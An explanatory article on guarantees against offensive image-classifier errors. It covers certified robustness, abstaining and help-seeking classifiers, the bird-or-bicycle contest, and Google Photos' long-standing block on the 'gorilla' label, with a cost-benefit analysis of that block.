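A photo app doesn't need to protect every label equally, because labeling a person as a gorilla is far worse than labeling a gorilla as a rock. *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature-convex neural networks* (Pfrommer, 2023) makes a similar point about spam filters. Spammers try to pass off spam as legitimate email, not the reverse, so a spam filter needs certificates only for spam, its sensitive class.

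Pfrommer's classifier has two parts. The first, $\varphi$, turns the input into a list of features that can change only so fast as the input changes. The second, $g$, turns the features into a total, and a positive total means the sensitive class. Engineers restrict $g$ to be convex, or bowl-shaped, so that its graph never drops below a flat plane touching it at any point. That plane gives the certified radius directly:

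$$r(x) = \frac{g(\varphi(x))}{\mathrm{Lip}(\varphi)\,\lVert \nabla g(\varphi(x)) \rVert_*}$$

The numerator is the total. The denominator is the fastest rate at which the features can change, multiplied by the steepness of $g$ at that point. If the total is 3, the steepness is 2 and the features change no faster than the input, the total can't reach zero within a distance of 1.5. The calculation takes milliseconds because it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. The bound holds with certainty, whereas a smoothing certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

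For a photo app, the sensitive class could be "contains a person", and the app could withhold animal labels whenever the total is positive. If the classifier detected a person in a photo, no small change to that photo could switch off the protection. But in 2015, Google's first repair appears to have failed on photos where its software had not detected a face. Such photos would have a negative total here and get no certificate.

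The restriction on $g$ also reduces accuracy. Without the first part, the photos outside the sensitive class have to form a convex set, meaning that every blend of two photos outside the class is also outside it. A network of this kind, trained to tell cats from dogs in small photos, classified only 73.4 percent of its own training photos correctly. Pfrommer reports a proof that some network of the same kind classifies all of those photos correctly, but leaves finding it as an open problem.

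### A bound that covers every input

All the certificates so far start from a particular photo. Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, removed that requirement by using a simpler classifier with two labels. Its total for an input $x$ is a weighted sum of smooth bumps, each centred on a training example $x_i$:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x)$$

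Since the width and weight of every bump are known, there is a limit on how fast the total can change anywhere, even far from all the training examples. The method uses this limit in three steps:

1. Set two marks for a confident answer, at the totals below which 5 percent and 95 percent of the training examples fall.
2. Divide the space of possible inputs into boxes, and work out the most that changing one pixel could raise the total from any starting image.
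3. Add up the largest of these amounts until they reach the gap between the marks. At least that many pixels must change to turn one confident answer into the other.

The largest problem Smith and colleagues tried was telling handwritten 0s from 1s in 28-by-28-pixel images. They used the 475 pixels that varied between the classes and condensed 1,000 training images into four representative points. With the best settings, the classifier got every test image right, and at least 76 pixels had to change to turn a confident 0 into a confident 1 or the reverse. This was because the score thresholds for a confident 0 and a confident 1 were 4.9 apart, and even the most influential pixels could each change the score by only about 0.065 on average.

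Other problems gave weaker bounds. For a classifier that told 3 from 5 in images of 8 by 8 pixels with just over 80 percent accuracy, the method guaranteed that at least three pixels had to change to reverse a prediction. On a set of emails with 57 inputs each, it couldn't rule out that changing one input would reverse the prediction. The true limits may be somewhat higher than the proved ones. In one model, the method proved a minimum of three pixels, but the best attack that Smith and colleagues found needed five.

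The method reportedly scales to hundreds of inputs, but a photo of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 300 times as many values as the largest problem reported. Proofs about neural networks over a whole range of inputs deal with even smaller problems. VNN-COMP's problem set of this kind concerns control systems described by two to six numbers. The winning tool proved 6 of the 12 statements and refuted the other 6.

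The bound covers unforeseen inputs, but it doesn't guarantee that they are classified correctly. It guarantees only that no image confidently classified as a 0 lies within 75 pixels of one confidently classified as a 1. If somebody wrote a 1 in an unfamiliar style, the classifier might confidently label it a 0. The bound would still hold, and it would make the mistake harder to undo by changing a few pixels.

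### Whether such errors are inevitable

Goodfellow and Papernot raised the possibility that no verifier will ever fully succeed, because no classifier can be both accurate and completely robust. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved something close to this in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, under an assumption about how images are distributed.

They treat an image as a point in a cube with one dimension for each value, all running from 0 to 1. The images that truly belong to a class $c$ follow some probability density. Let $U_c$ be the highest value of that density, on a scale where images spread evenly over the whole cube would have a density of 1. Suppose the classifier gives the label $c$ to at most half of the cube. Then, for an image picked at random from the class, the probability is at least

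$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

that the classifier either gets it wrong or gives a different label to some image within a distance $\epsilon$. (The paper's formula has $2\pi$ in the exponent, but its own general inequality gives $\pi$.)

The result comes from a fact about high-dimensional cubes. If a region fills half of the cube, then the region and all points within a distance of 1 from it together fill at least 99.3 percent of the cube, however many dimensions there are. For a photo with 150,528 values, opposite corners of the cube are 388 apart, so a distance of 1 is tiny by comparison. Nearly every point in the cube is therefore close to the half where the classifier gives some other label.

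The theorem's strength depends on $U_c$. If images of a class are evenly spread, $U_c$ is 1 and almost all of them are vulnerable. Real photos are far from evenly spread, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Suppose that, once the earlier values in a photo are known, each further value can take only half of its range. The photos then fill a fraction $2^{-150{,}528}$ of the cube, and $U_c$ is at least $2^{150{,}528}$. With $U_c$ that large, the formula gives a probability above zero only for distances of about 182 or more, equivalent to changing every value by about 120 grey levels. Anyone would notice such a change, so the theorem would give no reason to expect small changes to cause errors.

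*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples with Small Hamming Distance* (2019) makes a related objection. Arguments of this type rely on most points in a high-dimensional region lying near its boundary, but natural images might all lie near the centre.

Shafahi and colleagues don't claim that real images meet their assumption. They call the question in their title ill-posed, and write that nobody can know the exact distribution of real images or the limits that follow from it. But they suspect that for complex images, the limits may be "far worse than our intuition tells us".

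Their experiments give that suspicion some support. They first enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that this makes classifiers no easier to fool once the size of the change is scaled to match, so the number of pixels is not the cause by itself. They then compared enlarged digits (3,136 values each) with small colour photos (3,072 values each). Classifiers were much easier to fool on the photos, even after training on attacked images. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the photos being more spread out, which would make $U_c$ smaller. A weakness in the particular classifiers they trained could also explain some of the difference.

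Even if the assumption holds, the theorem covers label changes in general, and most of them are not offensive. A small alteration that changes the label on a photo of a woman to "curtain" would satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a tagger with a separate yes-or-no output for "gorilla". Such a tagger presumably outputs "no" on far more than half of the cube, so the theorem covers only the "yes" class. For that class, it implies that photos of gorillas can lose their label, which is a harmless error.

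The general inequality behind the theorem does apply to the harmful direction. Even if the tagger labels only one billionth of the cube "gorilla", half of all possible images lie within a distance of 2.4 of that region. But nearly all of those images look like static, and the inequality doesn't determine whether any of them is a photo of a person.

Shafahi and colleagues also point out that their theorems assume a classifier that labels every point in the cube. A classifier that can answer "don't know" might avoid the limit by labeling only a very small region, although an attacker could still alter ordinary photos so that it answers "don't know".

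## Guarantees for a classifier that may decline to answer

A classifier abstains when it gives no answer on an input, and its coverage is the share of inputs it does answer. A photo app already abstains when no label's score reaches its threshold, and blocking "gorilla" amounts to abstaining on one label for every photo. But a threshold alone guarantees nothing, because a neural network can give a very high score to a label that is plainly wrong.

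### Answering only when every consistent rule agrees

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) shows when a classifier can be certain. The classifier starts with a class of rules that includes the true one and discards every rule that gets a training example wrong. On a new input, it answers only if all the remaining rules agree. This is called perfect selective classification.

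Suppose the inputs are points on a line, and the true rule labels points inside some interval positive and all others negative. The training examples are positives at 2 and 5 and negatives at 1 and 8. The left end of the interval must then lie between 1 and 2, and the right end between 5 and 8.

| New input | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | Negative |
| Between 1 and 2 | None |
| From 2 to 5 | Positive |
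| Between 5 and 8 | None |
| 8 or more | Negative |

For instance, the intervals from 2 to 5 and from 2 to 7 both fit the examples, but the first labels 6 negative and the second labels it positive, so the classifier abstains on 6.

The classifier never makes a mistake, because it answers only when all the remaining rules agree, and the true rule is always among them. This holds for every input, however rare it is and whoever chose it, whereas a certified radius covers only inputs near a known one. El-Yaniv and Wiener also proved that no other method with the same guarantee can answer more often. For example, the true interval might run from 2 to 7, and a method that answered "negative" at 6 would then be wrong.

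The cost is coverage. If inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the two gaps take up 4 of the 10 units, so coverage is 60 percent. More examples narrow the gaps. If there are $|F|$ possible rules and $|X|$ possible inputs, then after $m$ random examples the coverage is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no lower than

$$1 - \frac{1}{m}\left(\ln 2 \cdot \min\{|F|, |X|\} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

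With 100 possible positions on the line, coverage is at least 92.8 percent with 1,000 examples and at least 99.3 percent with 10,000, both at 95 percent confidence. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) improves on El-Yaniv and Wiener's later coverage bounds, typically by at least a logarithmic factor.

With infinitely many rules, coverage can be zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener's example uses rules that separate positives from negatives with a straight line. The positives lie on one curve and the negatives on another, and the two curves bulge towards each other. However many training points there are, a new point on either curve sticks out slightly from the ones already seen, so some line that fits all the examples puts it on the wrong side. The classifier therefore abstains on every new input. A tagger commonly uses the same kind of rule in its last step, with a flat plane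 in more dimensions instead of a line.

If the inputs instead come from a finite mixture of Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions, such rules approach 100 percent coverage as training examples accumulate. Checking whether to abstain is also quick. The computer adds the new input to the training set as a positive and looks for a plane that separates the two classes, then does the same with the input as a negative. If both attempts succeed, the classifier abstains.

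### Why this certainty does not carry over to photos

The guarantee holds only if the true rule is in the class and all the training labels are correct. If the label at 8 was a mistake and the true interval runs from 2 to 10, the classifier will wrongly label 9 as negative instead of declining to answer.

Engineers can't rely on either premise for a neural network trained on photos. Nobody knows whether any setting of a network's weights would match human judgement on every photo. Large photo collections also contain labelling mistakes, and a single mistake is enough to eliminate the true rule.

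Even if both premises hold, such a classifier would almost never answer. A network with millions of adjustable numbers can usually fit all of its training photos plus one new photo, whichever label the new photo gets. Consistent networks would therefore disagree about whether to label Alciné's friend "person" or "gorilla", but they would disagree just as much about an ordinary picture of a dog. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) notes that the unanimity rule can abstain on every test input even when the source of the inputs hasn't changed. For images of 100 by 100 pixels, the coverage formula would require so many training photos that the number has more than 72,000 digits.

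The guarantee also covers only false answers, so it would not prevent a true but insulting label unless engineers trained the classifier on forbidden pairs instead.

Five years later, Wiener and El-Yaniv's *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* (2015) dealt with labelling mistakes. Their method keeps every rule whose training error is close to the lowest and answers only where all of those rules agree. With high probability, its answers match those of the best rule in the class. But if that rule labels a dim photo of a Black woman "gorilla", a classifier that matches it will do so too.

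The threshold for "close to the lowest" is also loose. For intervals on a line with 10,000 examples, their formula at 95 percent confidence keeps every rule whose error is within about 27 percentage points of the lowest. With so many rules kept, they often disagree, so coverage is low. Exact calculation is also hard, so their experiments on medical data used an approximation.

### Test inputs from anywhere

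If guaranteeing no errors means declining too many inputs, a classifier might be allowed a few errors so that it can answer more often. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) showed that this is possible even when an attacker picks the test inputs. The attacker knows the training examples, the true rule and the trained classifier, and may submit any inputs. However, the classifier receives the whole batch of test inputs, without labels, before it selects which ones to answer.

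Their method, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier $h$ that fits all the training examples.
2. Look for another rule in the class that also fits them but disagrees with $h$ on as many of the test inputs as possible.
3. If the two disagree on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the batch, abstain wherever they disagree, and go back to step 2 with the inputs that are left.
4. Otherwise stop, and answer the remaining inputs with $h$.

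The true rule is one of the candidates in step 2, so when the search stops, $h$ disagrees with it on at most a share $\epsilon$ of the batch. Each round removes more than that share, so there are at most $1/\epsilon$ rounds. Because the method never abstains on a training example, it will rarely abstain on new inputs from the same source.

In the interval example, suppose $h$ is the interval from 2 to 5, the batch has 1,000 inputs and $\epsilon$ is 1 percent. If 300 of the inputs lie between 5 and 8, the method finds a longer interval that disagrees with $h$ on all of them, and abstains. If only four inputs lie in the two gaps, it answers them, and up to four of those answers may be wrong. A perfect selective classifier would have abstained on those four.

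Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For intervals it is 2, because no interval can make the outer two of three points positive and the middle one negative. With $n$ training examples and $n$ test inputs, let

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

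With probability at least $1-\delta$, the classifier gives wrong answers on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of any test batch the attacker chooses. It also abstains on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of ordinary inputs. Abstentions on the attacker's inputs cannot be limited in this way, because an attacker could submit a batch that resembles nothing in the training set.

A low error rate doesn't guarantee that errors never happen. For intervals at 95 percent confidence, the formula allows about 760 errors in a batch of 10,000 and about 9,150 in a batch of a million, so the permitted number of errors rises with batch size even though the permitted rate falls. Abstaining on more of the ordinary inputs can lower the error rate further. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes, no method can make the sum of the error rate and the rate of abstention on ordinary inputs fall faster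 than $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to a constant factor.

The guarantee requires far more data for neural networks. With a VC dimension of a million, which is modest for a large network, getting $\epsilon$ down to 1 percent takes about 800 billion labelled training photos and a test batch of the same size. Also, if the best rule in the class is wrong on 2 percent of inputs, no method can guarantee that errors and needless abstentions will both stay below 5 percent.

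### Why the classifier has to see the test inputs

A classifier that decides in advance which inputs to answer cannot defend against an attacker who keeps resubmitting one photo it misclassifies, because each copy looks normal and the attack is detectable only from the batch as a whole.

Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this with classifiers trained on eight handwritten lower-case letters, with 7,000 examples of each. For each letter, they took one example that a classifier got wrong and made 3,000 near-copies, each with a barely visible change to a single pixel. SelectiveNet, a neural network with a built-in option to abstain, had an error rate of 0.02 percent on ordinary letters and 76.78 percent under this attack. A simple version of their approach, which trains a second program to tell test inputs from training inputs, made few errors and rarely abstained needlessly under the same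 attack.

SelectiveNet did well on a more natural change, the addition of capital letters, which it had never seen. It abstained mostly on the capitals and had an error rate of 0.81 percent. An ordinary abstaining network may therefore cope with some unforeseen inputs but still have no defence against one that is repeated.

A photo app has a batch of inputs to examine if it sorts a user's library overnight, but not if it labels each photo as it arrives. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a filter for offensive images could run again each day and flag suspicious groups later. This would limit how long an insult stays on the screen, though some users would already have seen it. The method also assumes that the right answers stay the same between training and use, so it wouldn't cover a word that became offensive in the meantime.

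Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using abstention in place of representative training data. If a face classifier trained mostly on light-skinned people abstains mostly on dark-skinned ones, it makes fewer wrong predictions about them but serves them worse. In a photo app, abstaining would replace a demeaning label with the kind of erasure Katzman and colleagues describe.

### Putting a price on abstention

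How often a classifier should abstain depends on how bad a missing label is compared with a wrong one. Kalai and Kanade make this explicit by charging 1 for an error and a smaller price $\alpha$ for an abstention. Their method considers every rule that fits the training data, works out the total cost if that rule were the true one, and chooses the abstentions that make the worst of these totals as small as possible. The expected cost per test input is then at most

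$$\alpha D + \frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n}$$

where $D$ measures how different the test source is from the training source, from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources with nothing in common.

Suppose an abstention counts as a tenth of an error, and a tenth of the test inputs are of a wholly new kind. For intervals and a million inputs, the first term of the bound is 0.01 and the second is 0.000086. The total is about the same as if the classifier knew which inputs were new and abstained on those. When the source hasn't changed, the bound allows the equivalent of 86 errors per million inputs, compared with 9,150 under Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee.

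This looks much better, but it depends on $\alpha$, the harm of abstaining relative to the harm of a mistake. An insult is far worse than a missing label, and if it is a million times worse, $\alpha$ is one millionth. In a batch of fewer than a million photos, the policy that minimizes worst-case harm is then to abstain wherever any two consistent rules disagree, because labelling even one doubtful photo risks more harm than abstaining on all of them would do. This is El-Yaniv and Wiener's rule again, and with a neural network it leaves almost no photos labelled.

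### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, drop the requirement to see the batch. Inputs arrive one at a time, and an attacker can insert any number of them. The classifier answers or abstains, then learns the correct label. It is penalized for every wrong answer and for every abstention on an ordinary input, but not for abstaining on the attacker's inputs.

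If the classifier has the distribution of ordinary inputs, its expected total loss over $T$ inputs grows no faster than $d^2 \log T$. Going from a million inputs to a trillion only doubles that limit, and the number of inputs the attacker adds doesn't affect it. Without the distribution, Goel and colleagues have guarantees only for some simple classes, and the limit grows roughly with the square root of $T$. Heinzler's master's thesis at ETH Zurich, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), corrects inaccuracies in their arguments and extends the approach to noisy labels for one of the simplest classes, rules with a single cut-off on a line.

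A photo service would struggle to meet these conditions. It has no formula for how common each kind of photo is, and it rarely learns the correct label because most users don't report whether a label was right. The bound also limits only the number of mistakes and doesn't prevent any particular one. The classifier improves partly by making mistakes, which is reasonable for learning to tell goats from dogs but would mean insulting people to learn which labels are offensive.

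### Asking for help

A classifier that abstains can also pass the input to a person. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can make irreparable mistakes. In each round, the learner receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The learner's score is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round, which is the product of its chances in the individual rounds. It never sees those chances and learns only from the mentor.

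Plaut and colleagues assume that what is safe for one input is nearly as safe for a similar one. They first show that, even under this assumption, a learner will in the worst case almost certainly cause a catastrophe over a long enough run if the share of rounds in which it asks for help falls towards zero. This is true even if the mentor would never cause one.

The proof uses a world in which many small risks add up. In one example, a line has 10,000 sections, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe in each. The wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of 0.0025 percent each time. Over a million rounds, a learner limited to 1,000 questions can find out the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the others. It will take the wrong action about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about one in 77,000. Here 10,000 questions,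 one in each section, would have been enough. But if the share of rounds with questions shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows, there is always a world with many more sections than questions.

The second result is positive. It applies when the mentor's way of acting belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, meaning that a learner told the right answer after each round would make mistakes in a shrinking share of rounds. For some classes, the inputs also must not be too concentrated. Under these conditions, there is one algorithm for which the share of rounds spent asking for help goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, and so does the gap between its chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's.

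To keep mistakes rare, the algorithm uses a standard learning method that gives more weight to policies that have matched the mentor. It also checks for unfamiliar inputs, which keeps each mistake small. Before taking an action, it looks for a similar input on which the mentor chose that same action, and if none is close enough, it queries the mentor.

The number of questions depends heavily on how many numbers describe an input. With $n$ numbers and $T$ rounds, the main term in the bound on the share of rounds with a question is $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives:

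| Numbers per input | Share after a million rounds | Share after a trillion rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

These are upper limits, and a real system might ask less often. But a photo has many thousands of values, and even a good summary probably needs hundreds. At Google's 2020 volume of 28 billion photos and videos a week, asking about 1 percent would mean 280 million questions a week. At ten seconds each, answering them would take about 19,000 people working full time, and those people would see other people's private pictures.

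The assumption about similar inputs is also doubtful for photos. If the network's features place a dim photo of a woman close to a picture of a gorilla, the classifier could insult her by reusing the mentor's correct label for the gorilla. Together, the two results suggest that asking for help works when people can specify in advance what kind of judgement the mentor is making and which inputs count as similar, which nobody has managed to do for offensive labels.

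*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), a sequel, extends the positive result to learners whose actions change what happens next. The earlier algorithm only had to avoid catastrophe, which a learner could sometimes do by achieving very little. The new one must also perform nearly as well as the mentor, in a world with infinitely many possible situations, some mistakes it can't undo and no chance to start again. Under similar assumptions, its average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which it asks for help both go to zero. This matters more for a robot than for a photo tagger, since the label on one photo rarely affects which photo comes next.

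### The bird-or-bicycle contest

In September 2018, researchers at Google and OpenAI announced the bird-or-bicycle contest to test whether a classifier could achieve "zero confident classification errors" (Brown and Olsson, 2018, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*). People find the task very easy, but every known machine-learning method struggled with it when someone tried to fool the classifier.

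Under the rules Brown and colleagues planned, a defence fails if the classifier makes one confident mistake. The classifier has to label 80 percent of ordinary pictures correctly but may abstain on anything an attacker sends. Attackers have its code and can make pictures by any method, such as photographing a bird, drawing one with 3D software or pasting pictures together. Unclear pictures, such as a bird riding a bicycle, don't count.

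Half the prize money was for the first defence to survive 90 days, and the other half was for attackers. The organisers planned to publish new attacks every week, and each new defence would have to withstand all earlier attacks. A review board would choose which defences carried a prize.

The 80 percent rule makes the contest much harder. A classifier could abstain on every strange picture, but it has to answer most ordinary ones, and attackers can submit those too. If it is wrong on one ordinary bird picture in a million, an attacker with the code can run it on several million pictures on their own computers and submit a failure. The rules allowed a classifier to take up to a minute per picture on a graphics card, but even at that speed, an attacker with 100 cards could check about 13 million pictures in 90 days.

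Before the main contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed types of attack. One rotated and shifted the pictures, and the other two searched for small changes to the pixels. The table gives the accuracy of three entries when they could leave a fifth of the pictures unanswered:

| Entry | Ordinary pictures | Rotated and shifted | Small changes (SPSA) | Small changes (boundary attack) |
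|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, Google Brain, September 2018 | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy on the hardest of these attacks rose from almost zero to perfect in just over a year. But a perfect score on fixed attacks is a much weaker result than the contest was meant to produce. The boundary test had only 100 pictures, and with 80 answered and no mistakes, the failure rate on that attack could still be nearly 4 percent by the rule of three. Brown and colleagues had expected many entries to do well on the warm-up without resisting other attacks.

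After the December 2019 entry, the organisers announced that they were checking it and preparing to launch the main contest. The main contest appears never to have run, so no classifier has had to withstand 90 days of unrestricted attacks under these rules. The closest later work, by Goldwasser and colleagues, is theoretical. It also lets the attacker choose any input with full knowledge of the trained classifier, but it guarantees only a low error rate, whereas a single error would have lost the bird-or-bicycle contest.

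## Blocking the gorilla label: how it works and what it costs

Google has said little about its block on "gorilla", so most of what outsiders know comes from journalists who uploaded animal pictures to the app and searched for them.

### What the searches found

Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reported a test of Google Photos on 40,000 images, including many of animals. The app found pandas and poodles easily but gave "no results" for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". Searches for "baboon", "gibbon", "marmoset" and "orangutan" worked, as did searches for capuchin and colobus monkeys if they left out the word "monkey".

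The classifier evidently still recognised a capuchin, since searching for "capuchin" found it, but adding one blocked word to the search emptied the results. A Google spokesperson confirmed to the magazine that Google blocked the other three words as well as "gorilla".

Wired also uploaded 20 photos of chimpanzees and gorillas from two nonprofits. Some turned up in searches for "forest", "jungle" or "zoo", but the rest were hard to find. A blocked photo therefore stays in the user's collection and keeps its other labels, but those labels may not be enough to find it.

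The block didn't extend to all of Google's products. Google Lens, which identifies what a phone's camera sees, also failed to recognise gorillas. But Google Assistant and Cloud Vision, the image-labelling service Google sells to businesses, named them correctly, according to coverage of Wired's findings. Google therefore had software that could recognise gorillas, and it let some customers use it.

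In May 2023, The New York Times ran a smaller test with 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects. Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos and did well on most other animals, but it found none of the monkeys or apes.

| Search term | Google Photos, 2018 | Google Photos, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | Nothing | Nothing |
| Chimpanzee | Nothing | Nothing |
| Monkey | Nothing | Nothing |
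| Baboon | Found | Nothing |
| Orangutan | Found | Nothing |
| Lemur | Not reported | Found |

With so few images, the app could have missed a baboon by chance, but a Google spokesman, Michael Marconi, told the newspaper that the company had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape. Baboons and orangutans were still searchable in 2018, so Google must have widened the block within the next five years.

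The same test covered three competitors. Apple Photos found most animals but few primates, and a search for "gorilla" returned only photos containing the word, such as one of a roll of Gorilla Tape. Microsoft OneDrive found no animals, so its failure to find gorillas isn't evidence that it blocks the label. Amazon Photos returned a mixture of primates for "gorilla" and was just as imprecise about other animals.

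Apple declined to comment, so its block can only be inferred from the pattern of search results. Users had noticed the pattern earlier. *Suggested Searches in Apple Photos* (2019) describes a search for "gorilla" that found nothing in a collection that included gorilla photos. The app suggested "Mammal" and "Elephant" instead. A month later, an iPhone owner wrote in *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device* (2019), a post on Apple's support forum, that "monkey" found nothing while "animals" brought up all the monkeys. Each of these results might just mean that Apple's classifier had no label for the animal. The 2023 results are harder to explain that way, because the app could find lemurs, which few people photograph, but not monkeys.

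### Whether the block survives in Gemini search

Google has since changed search in the app. Ask Photos, which uses Gemini models, lets people type a question such as "What did I eat on my trip to Barcelona?" According to Google's help page *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance*, a simple search such as "dog" brings up results straight away, and Gemini processes complex searches further. Users can still choose classic search, and since July 2026 they have been able to switch between the two on the results page (Mangalam, 2026, *Google Photos adds a quick toggle between AI and classic search*).

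Nobody appears to have published a controlled search for gorillas in either mode since 2023. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS* states that the block was still in place "nearly a decade later", but describes no test. Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, reports complaints that Ask Photos struggles to find a monkey at the zoo. A block would have this effect, but the same users complained that Ask Photos couldn't find photos containing particular text, which a block on animal labels wouldn't explain. WTOP's *Data Doctors* (2026) explains that the app also hides any photo whose confidence score falls below a threshold, so a search may return nothing even when no label is blocked.

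Anyone with zoo photos could test this in a few minutes by searching for "giraffe", "lemur" and "gorilla" in both modes. If only "gorilla" fails, despite several clear photos, a block is likely the reason. Until someone tries this, the best guess is that the block remains in classic search, since Google doesn't seem to have announced its removal. How Gemini handles the query is unknown.

A block is also harder to build for a search with an open vocabulary, because there is no list of labels from which Google could delete "gorilla". Google can refuse queries that contain certain words, but users can describe the same thing in other words.

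In August 2026, Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* reported a user's complaint that the app returned nothing for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" and "joints", in both Ask Photos and classic search, but showed the cannabis pictures for "hemp". The report rests mainly on one Reddit user, and Google had not yet explained the behaviour. If it is accurate, the app still blocks words in the Gemini era. The blocks are too narrow because they miss "hemp", and too broad because a carpenter who searches for "joints" presumably gets nothing.

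A word filter guarantees only that searches for the listed words return nothing. Google could block "gorilla", "ape" and "monkey", but a user might type "silverback", the name for an adult male gorilla, or search in another language. If the model then ranked a photo of a Black man as the closest match, the insult would be the same as in 2015.

Android Authority's *Google Photos might finally fix its most annoying search problem* (2026) described a test version of Google Photos that automatically passes a query to Ask Photos when classic search finds nothing. Classic search never returns results for a blocked word, so every blocked query would go to Gemini unless Google blocked it there too.

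Apple faces the same difficulty. Its current software lets people search by describing a picture, and Apple gives "Maya skateboarding in a tie-dye shirt" as an example.

### When "never show" is the right rule

Marconi told The New York Times that Google kept the block because the benefit of the label "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, a co-founder of Google's Ethical AI group who worked with the Photos team after the incident, told the newspaper that she supported removing the label "at least for a while". She weighed how often anyone needs to label a gorilla against the harm of repeating a racist stereotype.

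Neither of them gave numbers, but the argument can be written as a calculation. For a given photo, let $p$ be the chance that it shows a gorilla and $q$ the chance that it shows a person whom the classifier has mistaken for one. Let $b$ be the benefit of a correct label and $C$ the harm of an insulting one. Hiding the label gains and costs nothing, so the app should show it only if

$$p\,b > q\,C$$

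Suppose a correct label is worth 1 and an insult does a million times as much harm. The rule becomes

$$q < \frac{p}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Even for a photo that almost certainly shows a gorilla, the chance that it shows a person has to be below one in a million.

A network can easily output a probability that small, but it may be wrong. Suppose the network scores a photo 0.99 for "gorilla" and puts the chance that it shows a person at one in ten million. The expected benefit of showing the label is 0.99 and the expected harm is 0.1, so the system shows the label under the rule. If one in 10,000 such photos actually shows a person, the expected harm is 100, which far exceeds the benefit.

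Engineers therefore need an upper limit on $q$ that they can defend with evidence. Call it $u$. Since $p$ can't be more than 1, no photo passes the test if

$$u \ge \frac{b}{C}$$

When $u$ is one in 10,000 and $b/C$ is one in a million, the rule hides the label on every photo, however clear the gorilla, which is the same as blocking it.

The limit is hard to reach because people take far more photos of each other than of gorillas. Take the earlier figure of 1.46 trillion uploads a year, and suppose that half show people and one in a million shows a gorilla. There would then be 730 billion photos of people and 1.46 million of gorillas, or 500,000 to one. A classifier that mislabeled only one in a billion photos of people as gorillas would still produce 730 offensive labels a year.

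The table shows how many insults a year would cancel out the benefit, if the app labels every gorilla correctly:

| Harm of an insult, in correct labels | Insults a year at which the label stops being worthwhile | Equivalent error rate on photos of people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14,600 | 1 in 50 million |
| 10,000 | 146 | 1 in 5 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 1.46 | 1 in 500 billion |

The rows also differ in how much checking Google would have to do. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one "gorilla" label in 100 falls on a person takes about 300 independent labelled photos without a mistake, which one employee could inspect in an hour. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 photos, and showing that it is below one in a million takes three million, or about two years' worth of all the gorilla photos on the service.

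So Google's reason is sound if an insult is roughly a million times worse than a missing label, but much weaker if it is a hundred times worse. Nobody has measured that ratio. It hardly mattered in the summer of 2015, because the app had just mislabelled more than 80 photos in one person's collection and Google had no evidence that it could prevent more. Eight years later it mattered a great deal, and Google didn't say what evidence would persuade it to restore the label, though Mitchell's "for a while" implies that some would.

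The value of $C$ also depends on whose harm is counted. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer scientist at Rice University, speculated to the newspaper that Google and Apple could by then tell primates from people, but feared that another failure would hurt their reputations. If a company counts damage to its own reputation as harm, blocking a label may be right for the company even when its users would be better off having the label.

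The benefit of labelling gorillas also varies. It is small for most people with a phone, but larger for a conservation project sorting pictures from remote cameras. Google helped build Wildlife Insights, a classifier for this purpose, because identifying species by hand takes so much labour. If the benefit of a correct label there is 1,000 and the harm of an insult is still a million, the limit on $q$ rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. This may also be partly why Cloud Vision kept the label.

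### What users lose

Searches for gorillas failed in the tests, but the tests didn't measure how many people this affected. Google says more than 370 million people searched their photos each month in 2025. If one in 10,000 of them looked for a monkey or an ape in a given month, the block would have disappointed about 37,000 people. That share is a guess, and The New York Times acknowledged that people may not often need to search for these animals.

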